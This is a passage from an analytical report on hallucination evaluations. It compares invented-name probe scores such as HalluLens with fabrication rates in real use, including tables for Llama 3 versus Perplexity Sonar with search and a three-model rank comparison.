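Jung and Gonen suggest that an empty search may help a model decline to answer a question about an invented name. But in the deployed financial chatbot, retrieval often had the opposite effect. The system found documents that did not contain the answer, and the chatbot answered anyway.

The results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that search can make models decline to answer less often when a name is real. Perplexity's Sonar models are built on Llama 3 and search the web before answering. The last column below is a rough estimate that combines the other three.

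| Model | Requests answered | Claims per answer | Unsupported claims | Unsupported claims per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 27.4 | 21.4% | 5.3 |
| Sonar Small, with search | 97.9% | 44.9 | 16.5% | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.1% | 30.3 | 13.0% | 3.5 |
| Sonar Large, with search | 97.7% | 40.9 | 14.8% | 5.9 |

Both Sonar models answered more of the requests and gave longer answers. The share of claims that were unsupported was lower for Sonar Small than for Llama 3 8B, but both Sonar models made more unsupported claims per request.

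Search may not be the only cause, since Perplexity also trained the models further. The scoring may also put models with search at a disadvantage, because a true claim from a page outside the researchers' collection would count as unsupported. Comparing the same model with search on and off is fairer. Sonar Small and Cohere's two Command R models did somewhat better with search, while Sonar Large did worse.

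These models are from 2024, and newer ones use search much better, as Claude Opus 4.5's results on HalluHard show. But search may still help more with invented names than with obscure real ones, so developers should test the two separately, with the finished product's search settings.

The invented names also need to be new. Once a benchmark's names are on the web, a search may find the list, along with an explanation that the names are invented.

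Jung and Gonen point out that search may also work less well in languages other than English. A model could then decline to answer questions about real things because it found too little about them. This would make the model less useful, but its score on invented names would stay the same or even improve.

Some products cannot use search. Jung and Gonen cite privacy, safety and limited resources as reasons, and note that these restrictions often apply where mistakes are most serious, such as in health care and national security. OpenAI also notes that many requests from developers who build on its models do not use browsing. A probe without search is the more relevant test for these uses.

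### Probe scores and real use for the same models

None of these studies of real use also tested the same models on invented names. OpenAI has production data but gives no separate score for invented names. Cho and colleagues studied one deployed chatbot, and Zhao and colleagues used names from real conversations but no invented ones. Jung and Gonen tested 21 models on invented names but did not measure their performance in real use.

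Combining studies provides only limited evidence that these tests predict fabrication in real use. GPT-4o accepted 42.3% of the invented names in HalluLens, and 12.9% of its claims in response to production prompts were incorrect. But we can't tell from one model whether models that accept more invented names also make more incorrect claims in production. The two rates are also harder to compare because OpenAI turned browsing on for the production test.

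Three models appear in both HalluLens and the study by Zhao and colleagues, though not necessarily in the same versions:

| Model | Invented names accepted | Unsupported claims about names from real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 39.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 7.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.4% | 24.9% |

The three models rank in the same order on both measures, which is mildly encouraging for probes. But three models would rank in the same order by chance one time in six, and Mistral 7B is much smaller and less capable than GPT-4o.

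OpenAI already has a method that could provide better evidence. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran the model on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and compared its behaviour with GPT-5.6 Sol's on matching tasks. The company could similarly run ten or more models on ordinary ChatGPT prompts, check their answers for fabrication, and also test each model with new invented names.

OpenAI has made a similar comparison for medical tests. Improvements on HealthBench Professional, a set of tasks for clinicians, predicted improvements on OpenAI's other, held-out evaluations much better than improvements on older versions of HealthBench did. Those evaluations are also tests, so the result does not show that HealthBench Professional predicts how well a model helps doctors in practice.
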